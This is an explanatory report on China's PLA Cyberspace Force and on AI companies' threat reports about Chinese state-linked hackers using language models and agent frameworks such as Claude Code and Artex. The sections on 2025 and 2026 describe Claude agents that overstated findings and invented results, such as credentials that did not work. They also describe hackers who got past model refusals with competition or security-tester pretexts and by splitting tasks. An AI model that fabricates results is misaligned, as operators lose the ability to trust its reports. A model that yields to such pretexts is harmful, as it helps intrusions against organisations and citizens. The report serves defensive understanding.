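# China's military Cyberspace Force and the reported misuse of commercial AI models by Chinese state-linked hackers

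## What is the Cyberspace Force, and who else hacks for the Chinese state?

The Cyberspace Force is the cyber operations arm of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. It became a separate arm on 19 April 2024 and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA. Since February 2024, four American companies, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have published threat reports about hackers linked to China. These are public accounts of hostile activity on a company's own service or in its customers' networks. According to the reports, the hackers use large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to help them break into networks.

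The companies often call such hackers "state-sponsored", which does not necessarily mean they are soldiers. The term could refer to the PLA, but it could equally refer to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and secret police ministry; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary police; or a private contractor working for any of the three. When Anthropic attributed an intrusion campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025, it did not name an agency.

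### The reorganisation of April 2024

Until 2024 the PLA's main cyber units belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which Xi set up at the end of 2015 to bring military space, cyber and electronic warfare into one organization. Dahm (2024), in *A Disturbance in the Force*, traces the cyber side, then called the Network Systems Department, to the old General Staff's Third Department, which handled electronic intelligence and cyber reconnaissance, and its Fourth Department, which handled electronic warfare and cyber attack.

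On 19 April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force and turned its Network Systems Department into the Cyberspace Force. The space department became the Aerospace Force, and a communications organisation became the Information Support Force. These three forces and an older logistics force are the PLA's four "arms". The arms appear to rank one step below the four services and the five theatre commands (regional joint headquarters), according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force.

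The Cyberspace Force already existed inside the Strategic Support Force before April 2024, according to *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow, 2025), and the US Defense Department was using the name in 2023. The April 2024 reorganization mostly removed a layer from the chain of command, so earlier operations could be the work of the same units under an older name.

Beijing has said little about why it dissolved the Strategic Support Force. According to CNA's *PLA UPDATE* (2024), the Defence Ministry portrayed the change as an effort to optimise the PLA's overall structure. Some analysts have suggested that the force was only ever an incubator for young space and cyber forces, or that corruption hastened its end. Wuthnow doubts both explanations, because the PLA has no precedent for setting up a major headquarters temporarily, and because the force's last commander disappeared for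 a time but reappeared without being charged. Wuthnow guesses that the headquarters had become a nuisance because it did little to coordinate its space and cyber halves and stood between them and the leadership.

### What the force is for

The defence ministry describes the Cyberspace Force as defensive. On the day of the reorganisation, its spokesman, Wu Qian, said that developing the force was important for detecting and countering network intrusions and for protecting China's "cyber sovereignty" (Jiang, 2024, *Developing Cyberspace Force crucial for network protection*, in the state newspaper China Daily). When the force first appeared in a parade, in September 2025, *Formations of Aerospace Force, Cyberspace Force, Information Support Force* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, similarly presented it as a sign of China's determination to safeguard its networks.

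Outside analysts describe the Cyberspace Force as an attacking force. According to Wuthnow, it handles offensive cyber operations and electronic warfare, while the Information Support Force defends military networks. The US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) gives the longest list of duties in its December 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*: cyberspace warfare, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance (roughly, intelligence from intercepted signals and penetrated networks), psychological operations and influence operations.

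The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests, because "countering" an intrusion can mean entering the intruder's own network, and Wu did not rule out attack. State media went slightly further. CGTN's *Information Warfare Group participates in V-Day parade* (2025) said the vehicles on parade could carry out "cyber and electronic countermeasures". Even so, the official account gives the Cyberspace Force a job that analysts mostly assign to its sister force. The parade is also weak evidence of capability. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* found a clear discrepancy between the official reports and the equipment on show, and suspected deliberate misdirection.

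The outside accounts disagree about psychological warfare. The force reportedly inherited a unit called the 311 Base, which directs propaganda at Taiwan. Dahm found very little evidence that the base's parent organisation ran such operations against anyone else, and thought Western assessments probably overstated its role.

### Costello's reconstruction

John Costello's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, gives the most detailed public account of how the force is organised. It identifies six main bases of equal rank. (In PLA usage, a "base" is a large command, not necessarily a place.) Five are regional Technical Reconnaissance Bases, which collect and analyse intelligence, each broadly matched to one of the military theatres. The sixth is the Cyberspace Operations Base, which works nationwide.

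| Body | Headquarters | Cover number | Known make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Technical Reconnaissance Base | Nanjing | Unit 32046 | About seven offices and a training group |
| Southern Technical Reconnaissance Base | Guangzhou | Unit 32053 | At least ten offices |
| Western Technical Reconnaissance Base | Chengdu | Unit 32058 | At least eight offices |
| Northern Technical Reconnaissance Base | Shenyang | Unit 32065 | At least ten offices |
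| Central Technical Reconnaissance Base | Beijing | Unit 32081 | At least six units in the Beijing area, and others elsewhere |
| Cyberspace Operations Base | Beijing | Unit 32087 | Cyber warfare, electronic warfare, psychological warfare, research |

The regional bases absorbed signals-intelligence bureaus from the navy, the air force, the old military regions and the General Staff, and split up some of them. One naval bureau's former headquarters in Beijing is now under the Central base, while most of its former subordinate units are under the Eastern base. The bases support the theatre commands but answer to the Cyberspace Force. Costello reads this as partly political, a way for the Central Military Commission to keep control over what the theatres know.

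The Cyberspace Operations Base is the part of the force most relevant to reports of hacking, because Costello places the PLA's offensive cyber forces there. Its research units look for software vulnerabilities, work on breaking encryption and develop ways around security products. Their stated purpose is defence, but their findings also supply tools for attack. One of these units appears to descend from the institute whose members US prosecutors charged in 2020 over the breach of the credit bureau Equifax. Before the reforms, each service and department found its own vulnerabilities and built its own tools. Pooling that work makes operations cheaper and, in Costello's view, has probably helped make them more disciplined. Shared tools also make it harder for outsiders to tell which PLA unit carried out an operation.

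Costello worked from thousands of recruitment notices, public procurement documents, academic papers and news items. These sources are useful because a unit has to tell universities roughly what it does and where graduates would live, and has to give contractors an address when it wants a building. With enough of them, an analyst can establish that a unit exists, where it is, which older unit it grew out of and what skills it hires. They do not reveal whom the unit has hacked, on whose orders or with what software, and they do not link particular intrusions to particular offices.

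Much of the cited material also predates the Cyberspace Force. The description of the Operations Base's duties comes from a December 2020 university notice, and the Eastern base's address comes from a 2018 tender. The reconstruction therefore largely describes the Strategic Support Force and assumes, reasonably, that the units kept their work when the headquarters above them was dissolved.

The published accounts are also inconsistent in places. Costello's article lists Unit 32081 both as the Central reconnaissance base and among the Operations Base's cyber units, perhaps because one base has lent some sections to the other. Costello gives "Information Technology Force" as another name for the Operations Base, but Wuthnow describes a force of that name that existed alongside the cyber force before 2024. The Department of War supports Costello's general account of the force's duties, but its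 discussion of PLA cyber operations does not mention the regional bases or the Operations Base. The broad outline looks sound, but the placement of individual units is less certain.

### Ministries, police and contractors

The MSS also hacks for China, chiefly to gather foreign intelligence and to target people whom the party regards as a political threat. The PLA's work leans more towards military intelligence and preparation for war, though a telephone company or a foreign ministry is a natural target for both. The Ministry of Public Security appears less often in reports of foreign espionage, but it also buys hacking services. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged two of its officers along with employees of the contractor i-Soon.

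The researcher Kieran Green treats cyber militias as another part of China's network warfare forces, in a talk introduced by the US Army blog post *598. Mobilizing Cyber Power* (Chauhan, 2026).

Contractors are the main reason it is hard to tell PLA hacking from MSS hacking. In August 2025, security and intelligence agencies from thirteen countries issued a joint advisory on a campaign that had targeted telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks since at least 2021. The advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), links the operations to at least three companies: Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. According to the advisory, all three supply cyber products and services to Chinese intelligence, including several units of the PLA and the MSS.

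The advisory identifies the customers but does not establish which of them ordered which intrusion, or whether the companies sometimes stole data before looking for a buyer. The campaign the agencies describe partly overlaps with what the security industry calls Salt Typhoon, but they decline to use that label and caution that the industry's groupings may not match their own understanding one for one. The Department of War attributes Salt Typhoon to "a Chinese cybersecurity firm" and adds only that such firms "could provide useful information to the PLA".

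In August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said that a state-sponsored group called QTFY, employed by the company Nanjing Xinjiuwei, had built and operated them, and it listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the group's victims. QScan searched for vulnerable internet-connected devices and infected them automatically. QTRouter then passed hackers' traffic through the infected devices, so that an attack from China seemed to start in another country, or even near the victim. The platforms' main users were the MSS and the PLA, according to a US affidavit described in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026). QTFY may have other customers too, since *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it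 sells to the Chinese government "and others".

In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of two more tools, Microscan and FishHub, used for scanning networks and sending deceptive emails. *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several Chinese groups, including Flax Typhoon, had used them.

China denies all of this. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that the August statement lacked evidence and accused the United States of attacking Chinese infrastructure, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The American case rests on a sworn affidavit, which most threat reports lack, but no defence has challenged it in court.

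### Four levels of attribution

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. Because there are so many possible customers, the rest of this account uses four levels to show how far each attribution goes.

| Level | What someone is claiming | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Located in China | The operators work from China | Language, working hours, network addresses, account details |
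| Backed by the state | A government body directs or pays for the work | Targets of interest to the state, no sign of profit, overlap with known state groups |
| Run by a named agency | The PLA, the MSS or the police ministry is in charge | Contracts, payments, intercepted messages, testimony |
| Run by a named unit | A particular bureau or military unit is in charge | Names of personnel, unit numbers, premises, internal records |

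In this report, "China-linked" means that evidence ties an actor to China without settling who directs it, while "state-sponsored" is a claim that the government backs the actor, without specifying an agency. More evidence of a link to China does not establish state backing, and more evidence of state backing does not identify the agency. For example, repeated signs that an operator keeps Beijing office hours don't reveal the operator's employer, since many criminals live in China too. The gap between state backing and a named agency is the widest because of contractors. An investigator may identify the company, the tools and even the staff and still not know whether the job was for the army or the MSS.

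A contractor who breaks into a network on a PLA unit's orders is carrying out a PLA operation but remains a civilian.

### What a model company can see

A company that runs a language model can read a hacker's prompts, meaning whatever the hacker typed or pasted in, and the model's outputs. These may include the name of a target, malicious code, an error message from a victim's server or a half-finished plan. Security firms usually have to infer such things from what an intruder leaves behind. The company also has the user's account and payment data and the network addresses they connected from.

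These records are mainly evidence of location and state backing, and the location evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a user there normally has to hide where the connection comes from. Services like QTRouter do this for professionals. Users can also get accounts from resellers and pay with someone else's card. What users write about themselves is also unreliable, because a hacker has good reason to pose as a student or a security tester if that makes the model more helpful.

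The company does not see who ordered the work, who employs the user, who receives the stolen data or what happens on other services, unless the user pastes in something that reveals it. Partners can fill some of the gaps by sharing technical indicators, such as the addresses, domains and file signatures of known operations, and Microsoft and Google have security businesses that also see intrusions from the victim's side. This information can connect an account to a known group, but it does not resolve any existing uncertainty about that group. A hacker who switches to a model with downloadable weights and runs it on their own machines leaves no prompts with any company.

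## What did Chinese groups first use chatbots for?

Between February 2024 and autumn 2025, AI companies mostly caught Chinese groups using chatbots for routine work: looking things up, translating, fixing code and drafting emails. The model gave advice or wrote a piece of code, and a person decided what to do with it.

### The first disclosure

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups: two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The companies already knew of these groups. Microsoft tracks more than 300 groups, along with the servers and online identities they use, and it told OpenAI what activity it had seen from known groups' infrastructure so that OpenAI could look for misuse on its own platform.

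Charcoal Typhoon, which US prosecutors later connected to the contractor i-Soon, targets sectors including government, universities, telecommunications, oil and gas, and IT, mainly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It also targets people around the world who oppose China's policies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that the group used chatbots to research companies and security tools, debug code, generate scripts and create text that was likely for phishing (deceptive emails that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password). Microsoft also saw the group request translations and the kind of commands an intruder needs after getting into a system. Microsoft described this use as a "limited exploration".

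Salmon Typhoon has targeted US defence contractors, government agencies and the encryption industry. Throughout 2023 it used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people, regional politics and other hacking groups. It also asked them to translate technical papers, fix coding errors and explain common ways to hide a running program on a computer. When it asked for help with potentially malicious code, the model refused.

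OpenAI terminated the accounts it had identified, and Microsoft disabled all the accounts and assets it associated with the two groups. Neither company would give the number of accounts or the volume of activity, according to Arab News' *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* (2024). Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, rejected "groundless smears and accusations against China".

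The companies claimed that both Chinese groups were state-backed but named no agency for either. In the same post, Microsoft linked the Russian group to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence and the Iranian group to the Revolutionary Guard. Microsoft therefore had no general policy against naming agencies, so it either didn't know which Chinese agency was responsible or wasn't prepared to say.

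OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4 with outside experts and found that it offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work beyond what hackers could already do with public tools that don't use AI. The hackers' activity was consistent with that finding. Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored. These judgements applied to the models of the time and soon became outdated. By September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic was reporting that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its latest threat report.

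In May 2024, a source warned OpenAI that another group, SweetSpecter, was emailing malware to the company's employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Security controls kept the messages out of work inboxes. While tracing the infrastructure behind the emails, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that had asked about software vulnerabilities, ways into a car manufacturer's systems and subjects that would interest government employees. In *SweetSpecter* (2024), OpenAI said it had banned the accounts and had seen no novel capabilities. It called the group a "suspected China-based adversary", a tentative claim about its location.

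### Google's study of Gemini

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered many more groups. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the company did the research over 2024. Like Microsoft, Google started with government-backed groups that it already tracked. Its analysts matched technical signals from those groups and their infrastructure to activity on Google's services, then examined the prompts, partly using a language model.

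Google found more than 20 China-backed groups using the Gemini web app, compared with more than ten from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia, though the Iranian groups used it the most. Google compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to automate or troubleshoot routine tasks.

| Stage of an intrusion | What Chinese groups asked about |
|---|---|
| Researching a target | US military and IT organisations, US government networks, public information about US intelligence staff, and the domain names of targets in eight countries |
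| Preparing code and tools | Understanding a malicious script, troubleshooting a network tool, and writing code to read a computer's logs remotely |
| Going deeper after a break-in | Installing an email plug-in silently on every computer, locating administrators' machines, and recording passwords on a server |
| Moving data | Uploading large files to a cloud storage service |

The requests about going deeper into a network are the most revealing, because someone who wants to install software silently across an organisation is either its administrator or an intruder who already has considerable access. Google could tell which because it knew who was asking.

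Some requests failed. One Chinese group could not get help taking apart Carbon Black, a security product that detects intruders. Another, APT41, asked Gemini for details of the computer systems it runs on, such as its network configuration, and got only general public information. Google also saw a handful of failed attempts by government-backed hackers to defeat Gemini's safety controls with prompts copied from the internet, but did not say which countries' groups had made them.

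Google concluded that the hackers were becoming more productive but not developing novel capabilities, and that current models alone were unlikely to give them a breakthrough. It expected this to change as new models and agents appeared.

Google called all of the Chinese groups "government-backed" but named only APT41 and gave no evidence for the others, so outsiders cannot check whether the label is equally well founded for all of them.

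### The cases of 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two long-known groups, APT5 (Keyhole Panda) and APT15 (Vixen Panda). According to OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), some users edited scripts and looked for public information on US Special Operations Command, satellite communications and government identity cards. Others administered servers, wrote software and set up language models such as China's DeepSeek on their own systems. One researched how a model could run a security test by reading the results of each step and proposing the next, an early sign of interest in agents. OpenAI again found no novel capabilities.

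OpenAI described the groups as "publicly attributed" to China's government. This claim of state backing relies on what others had concluded about APT5 and APT15. The research topics would interest the PLA, but also the MSS or a contractor hoping to sell to either.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described the most serious case of this period. A Chinese hacker or group had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnam, and seemed to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Claude helped write scanning tools, worked on ways to obtain passwords and gain higher privileges, analysed the reconnaissance results and helped plan movement through networks. Anthropic responded by adding monitoring and sharing intelligence with "relevant authorities".

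Anthropic counted uses of Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The count shows how widely the hackers used Claude but not how much they depended on it, since a single question could be enough to count a category. Anthropic's report described apparent victims, whereas earlier reports had mostly described requests that might support an intrusion.

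The attribution is weaker than the account of the hacking. Anthropic called the actor Chinese and its behaviour "consistent with Chinese APT operations" (an APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable and usually state-backed group). It based this on the actor's working methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets, which suited China's interests in Southeast Asia. Anthropic firmly linked the actor to China but only suggested state backing, by calling the campaign a likely intelligence operation.

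OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a case with better outside evidence. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with a group that the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint call UTA0388 and UNK_DROPPITCH, respectively. At least one account had been opened with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Volexity, which had studied the group's phishing campaigns and malware, separately presented strong evidence that the group used language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*.

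The users wrote polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, posing as academics or people in industry. They often asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone or mention a particular institution, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also worked on malware, and OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so they mostly asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably used them elsewhere. They also looked into using DeepSeek to automate mass phishing, but OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead.

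OpenAI wrote that the activity had "hallmarks consistent with" operations serving Chinese intelligence requirements. It noted that the users used Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Communist Party. OpenAI came close to claiming state backing but did not rule out a contractor working on its own initiative.

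Google's next major update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), added three Chinese cases in November. In the first, Gemini refused to identify weaknesses in a system that the hackers had already compromised. They then pretended to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave them information that could help exploit the system. They kept using the same excuse for other tasks. This was a change from January, when Google reported that attempts to get around Gemini's controls had failed. Google said it had since strengthened the controls, but noted that the same questions would be harmless from a genuine contestant.

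In the second case, hackers needed help with unfamiliar systems, including cloud services. They had obtained access tokens for Amazon's cloud and asked Gemini how to use them. In the third case, in August 2025, APT41 sought help with disguising code and with code for several tools, including one for controlling compromised computers. Google disabled the first two groups' assets and said more generally that it disables accounts associated with bad actors.

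Google called the first group "China-nexus", meaning linked to China, and the second "suspected China-nexus", a less certain attribution. It described only APT41 as "PRC-backed", meaning backed by the Chinese state.

Google still classed the cloud case as a productivity gain, which shows how narrow the finding of "no novel capabilities" is. OpenAI, for example, asked whether its models gave hackers anything they could not have found in public sources. A model that provides only publicly available information can still teach a particular hacker something new or save weeks of reading. The same Google update also reported malware that queried a language model while running, including Russian malware used in live operations against Ukraine, but attributed none of it to a Chinese group. Later in November, Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, a Chinese campaign in which the model did much of the hacking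 itself.

### Why the reports cannot show how common this is

The companies' reports cover only misuse that they caught on their own services and chose to publish. The reports are good evidence that certain groups used chatbots in certain ways, but poor evidence of how many others did the same.

The misuse a company finds depends on where it looks. Microsoft and Google began with groups they already knew, so they could easily have missed an unknown group, or a known one that kept its chatbot accounts separate from its hacking infrastructure. OpenAI found SweetSpecter's accounts after a tip, and Anthropic found the Vietnam campaign through what it called "ad hoc threat hunting". Prompts alone may not identify a hacker. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that are innocent or harmful depending on who makes them.

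Google suggested it may have found so few Russian groups because they were avoiding Western platforms, running models locally or using another Western chatbot. Chinese groups could be doing the same, and OpenAI had twice seen them show interest in DeepSeek. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) expected hackers to run their own models within a year, leaving AI companies unable to see this kind of misuse. He was too pessimistic, at least about the timing, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of Claude up to August 2026.

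Companies also choose which cases to publish. Microsoft called the groups in its February 2024 post "a sample" and chose them to illustrate techniques that defenders should track. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues more generally that AI developers have become selective about what they disclose. One of its examples is Microsoft's failure to publish a report on the erratic behaviour of its Bing chatbot in 2023.

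Figures from these reports are therefore easy to misread. In June 2025, OpenAI said that four of the ten cases in its latest report probably originated in China. OpenAI had selected the ten cases, which included scams and influence operations, so they do not show that China accounts for 40% of misuse. A rise in published cases could mean that more hackers are using AI, or that companies are looking harder for them. Google's figure of more than 20 Chinese groups is the closest to a proper count, but it is only a minimum, because Google did not say how many Chinese groups it tracks in total.

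## What changed when AI agents began to carry out the intrusions?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which Claude carried out many steps of the intrusions. Earlier groups had mostly asked a chatbot for advice or code and then done the hacking themselves. An agent, a language model connected to software tools, can run a scan, read the results and choose the next command without waiting for a person.

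Anthropic judged that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled them GTG-1002, under its numbering system for groups that misuse its models.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. During the ten days it spent working out the extent of the campaign, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities.

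The hackers built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on a computer. They connected it to scanners, a web browser and other tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to software. Their system kept track of each attack, split it into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The hackers also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing.

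Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems and looked for weak points, at several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Identified vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
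| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded credentials, stolen data and progress | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

The records mattered because a campaign could run for days and pass from one operator to another. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group handed lasting access to other teams after the first intrusions had met their objectives.

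Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. For example, it reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Did the AI do 80 to 90 percent of the work?

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the "total effort". It also gave two worked examples with times for each side, which allow a rough check:

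| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Human share, using both minimums | Human share, using both maximums | Highest possible human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2% | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0% | 5.3% | 14.3% |

These are shares of the combined human and Claude time. In the first example, two minutes of human work and one hour of Claude's give a human share of 2/62, or about 3%. The human share is highest when the longest human time is combined with the shortest Claude time, which gives 10/70 in the first example and 20/140 in the second, both about 14%.

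The human share of time is therefore mostly well below the stated 10 to 20 percent of effort. The examples leave out the work of choosing targets and building the system, and may leave out some of the checking that Claude's false reports made necessary. This could explain the gap, but Anthropic did not define effort, so there is no way to tell. The two headline figures may also measure different things, since "tactical" work would normally exclude planning and "total effort" would include it.

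Anthropic said it based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Such measures tend to overstate how much of the work software does. A simple password-guessing script, for example, makes nearly all the requests in an attack, but few people would say it does nearly all the work. Anthropic also argued that the speed, at times several operations per second, proved that the model was acting autonomously. The speed does rule out a person typing each request, but it does not show how many of the decisions Claude made and how many the hackers had written into their system in advance.

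The claim that people mainly stepped in at a few approval points is more specific than the percentage and fits the examples better.

### The critics

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had oversold the case. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he didn't believe attackers could get such cooperation from models when everyone else had to put up with refusals and nonsense. Disguising the purpose of their requests had helped the hackers avoid refusals, and Anthropic had acknowledged that they also got nonsense from its model.

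Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher quoted by Ars Technica, said that the hackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic's own account supports this as far as techniques go. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers, and its custom work went into connecting them. But Anthropic concluded that attacks of this kind could spread quickly because they require so little original work. Beaumont and Anthropic largely agree about what happened, but he was judging the methods, while Anthropic was mostly interested in the use of AI to carry them out.

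The low number of successes is a better objection to Anthropic's broader claims. The company wrote that agents could now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, but a handful of intrusions from about 30 targets is hard to judge without knowing how a human team would have done against the same organisations. But the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, and a spy service might consider even one such intrusion a success.

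Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells Claude and used its report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards and that its model had invented results, admissions that do not obviously promote its product. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the disclosure by accusing people of using dubious studies to scare governments into regulating open models out of existence. Meta published such models, so it had a stake too. The more serious problem was that Anthropic published no prompts, logs or technical indicators that would have let outsiders check its account of Claude's role.

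### Evidence from the hackers' own servers

Better outside evidence of hackers using agents came in June 2026. The security firm Hunt.io was tracking servers connected to a piece of malware when it found one in Hong Kong whose files were open to anyone. Its 2,431 files included stolen source code, attack scripts and hundreds of output files from language models. According to Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), the hackers used Claude Code to run commands and manage sessions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-v4-pro to reason about the attacks and write scripts.

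The hackers had scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in ten countries. They had broken into a Thai government administrative system and an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints. Hunt.io also said they had exploited government systems in Taiwan, but the two Taiwanese victims it described were a chemical company and a telecommunications equipment maker. In the United States, it found scanning and copies, some unfinished, of pages from two local governments' websites, but no confirmed break-ins.

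Claude Code is a program that users can connect to another company's model. Hunt.io described DeepSeek as the "underlying reasoning model", so the hackers may have used Anthropic's software while sending few or no prompts to Anthropic's models.

Hunt.io said the evidence was consistent with hackers based in China but declined to name a group. The security firm Deepwatch, summarising the same research, attributed the activity with high confidence to "suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators". Hunt.io's published evidence does not support that greater confidence.

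In September, Hunt.io described a separate campaign in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), after a shared proxy address led it to five exposed servers. The operator's system, SecFlow, assigned reconnaissance, exploitation and reporting to different agents, and could switch between Claude, Qwen (a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba) and DeepSeek. One of its settings ran a model labelled DeepSeek through software made for Claude, which shows that the arrangement suspected in the first case was at least practical.

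SecFlow had the same weakness as GTG-1002's system. One agent reported a successful break-in without evidence, and the claim passed into the instructions for later tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the system kept assigning tasks that assumed the break-in had worked. An operator who doesn't check an agent's results can waste a lot of effort this way.

The targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. But the most extensive compromise was of a district government in Beijing, where the operator obtained 822 staff account records and some patients' health documents. It would be odd for a Chinese state hacker to break into a Chinese government body, though the evidence doesn't rule that out.

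### Artex

GTG-1002 and SecFlow's operator each had their own system for directing agents. Hackers could download such a system after a Chinese engineer published Artex, a tool for automated security testing, on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. Artex has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to an outside one. Its agents then plan and carry out the steps of a test or an attack.

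The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, saying that the attacks had nothing to do with him and that he had built Artex for learning, research and authorised testing. But modified copies and a paid edition were still circulating when the FBI issued an alert on 13 November, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The FBI said malicious use had begun by August. It credited security companies with most of the alert's details, including those about attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

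The security firm CrowdStrike attributes the best-documented Chinese espionage campaign using Artex to Vapor Panda, a state-sponsored group it has known since 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies DeepSeek and another commercial model as the AI behind the attacks. CrowdStrike has said only that the second model is available by subscription, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

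Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reported about 140 compromises in 11 days, but that figure includes unconfirmed break-ins. It comes from CrowdStrike's statement that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine organisations.

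CrowdStrike had recovered transcripts of the agents' work, which showed planning agents giving tasks to worker agents while a human operator supervised and occasionally told them what to go after next. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Agents typically reread much of their earlier work at every step, so a total like this counts much of the same text repeatedly. If each step involved 100,000 tokens, 1.4 billion would be enough for 14,000 steps.

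Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told Kapko that human intruders had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, whereas attacks with Artex could exceed 1,500. He also said that the attacks showed nothing new except speed and scale. Beaumont had said something similar about GTG-1002, but Meyers was much more worried. Greater speed and scale matter even without a new technique, because they let a small team pursue 200 targets at once.

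Joe Lin, chief executive of the American offensive cyber company Twenty, said that hackers using such tools give up some stealth and depth in exchange for speed (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

Microsoft has seen other Chinese groups use Artex. Its report *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon and Storm-0940, along with two North Korean groups and a criminal one. The evidence varies greatly between groups. Microsoft had described Storm-0940's operations, including several intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours, but as Robinson's *Microsoft lists Salt Typhoon among ARTEX users* (2026) notes, it did not link Salt Typhoon to any particular campaign or victim.

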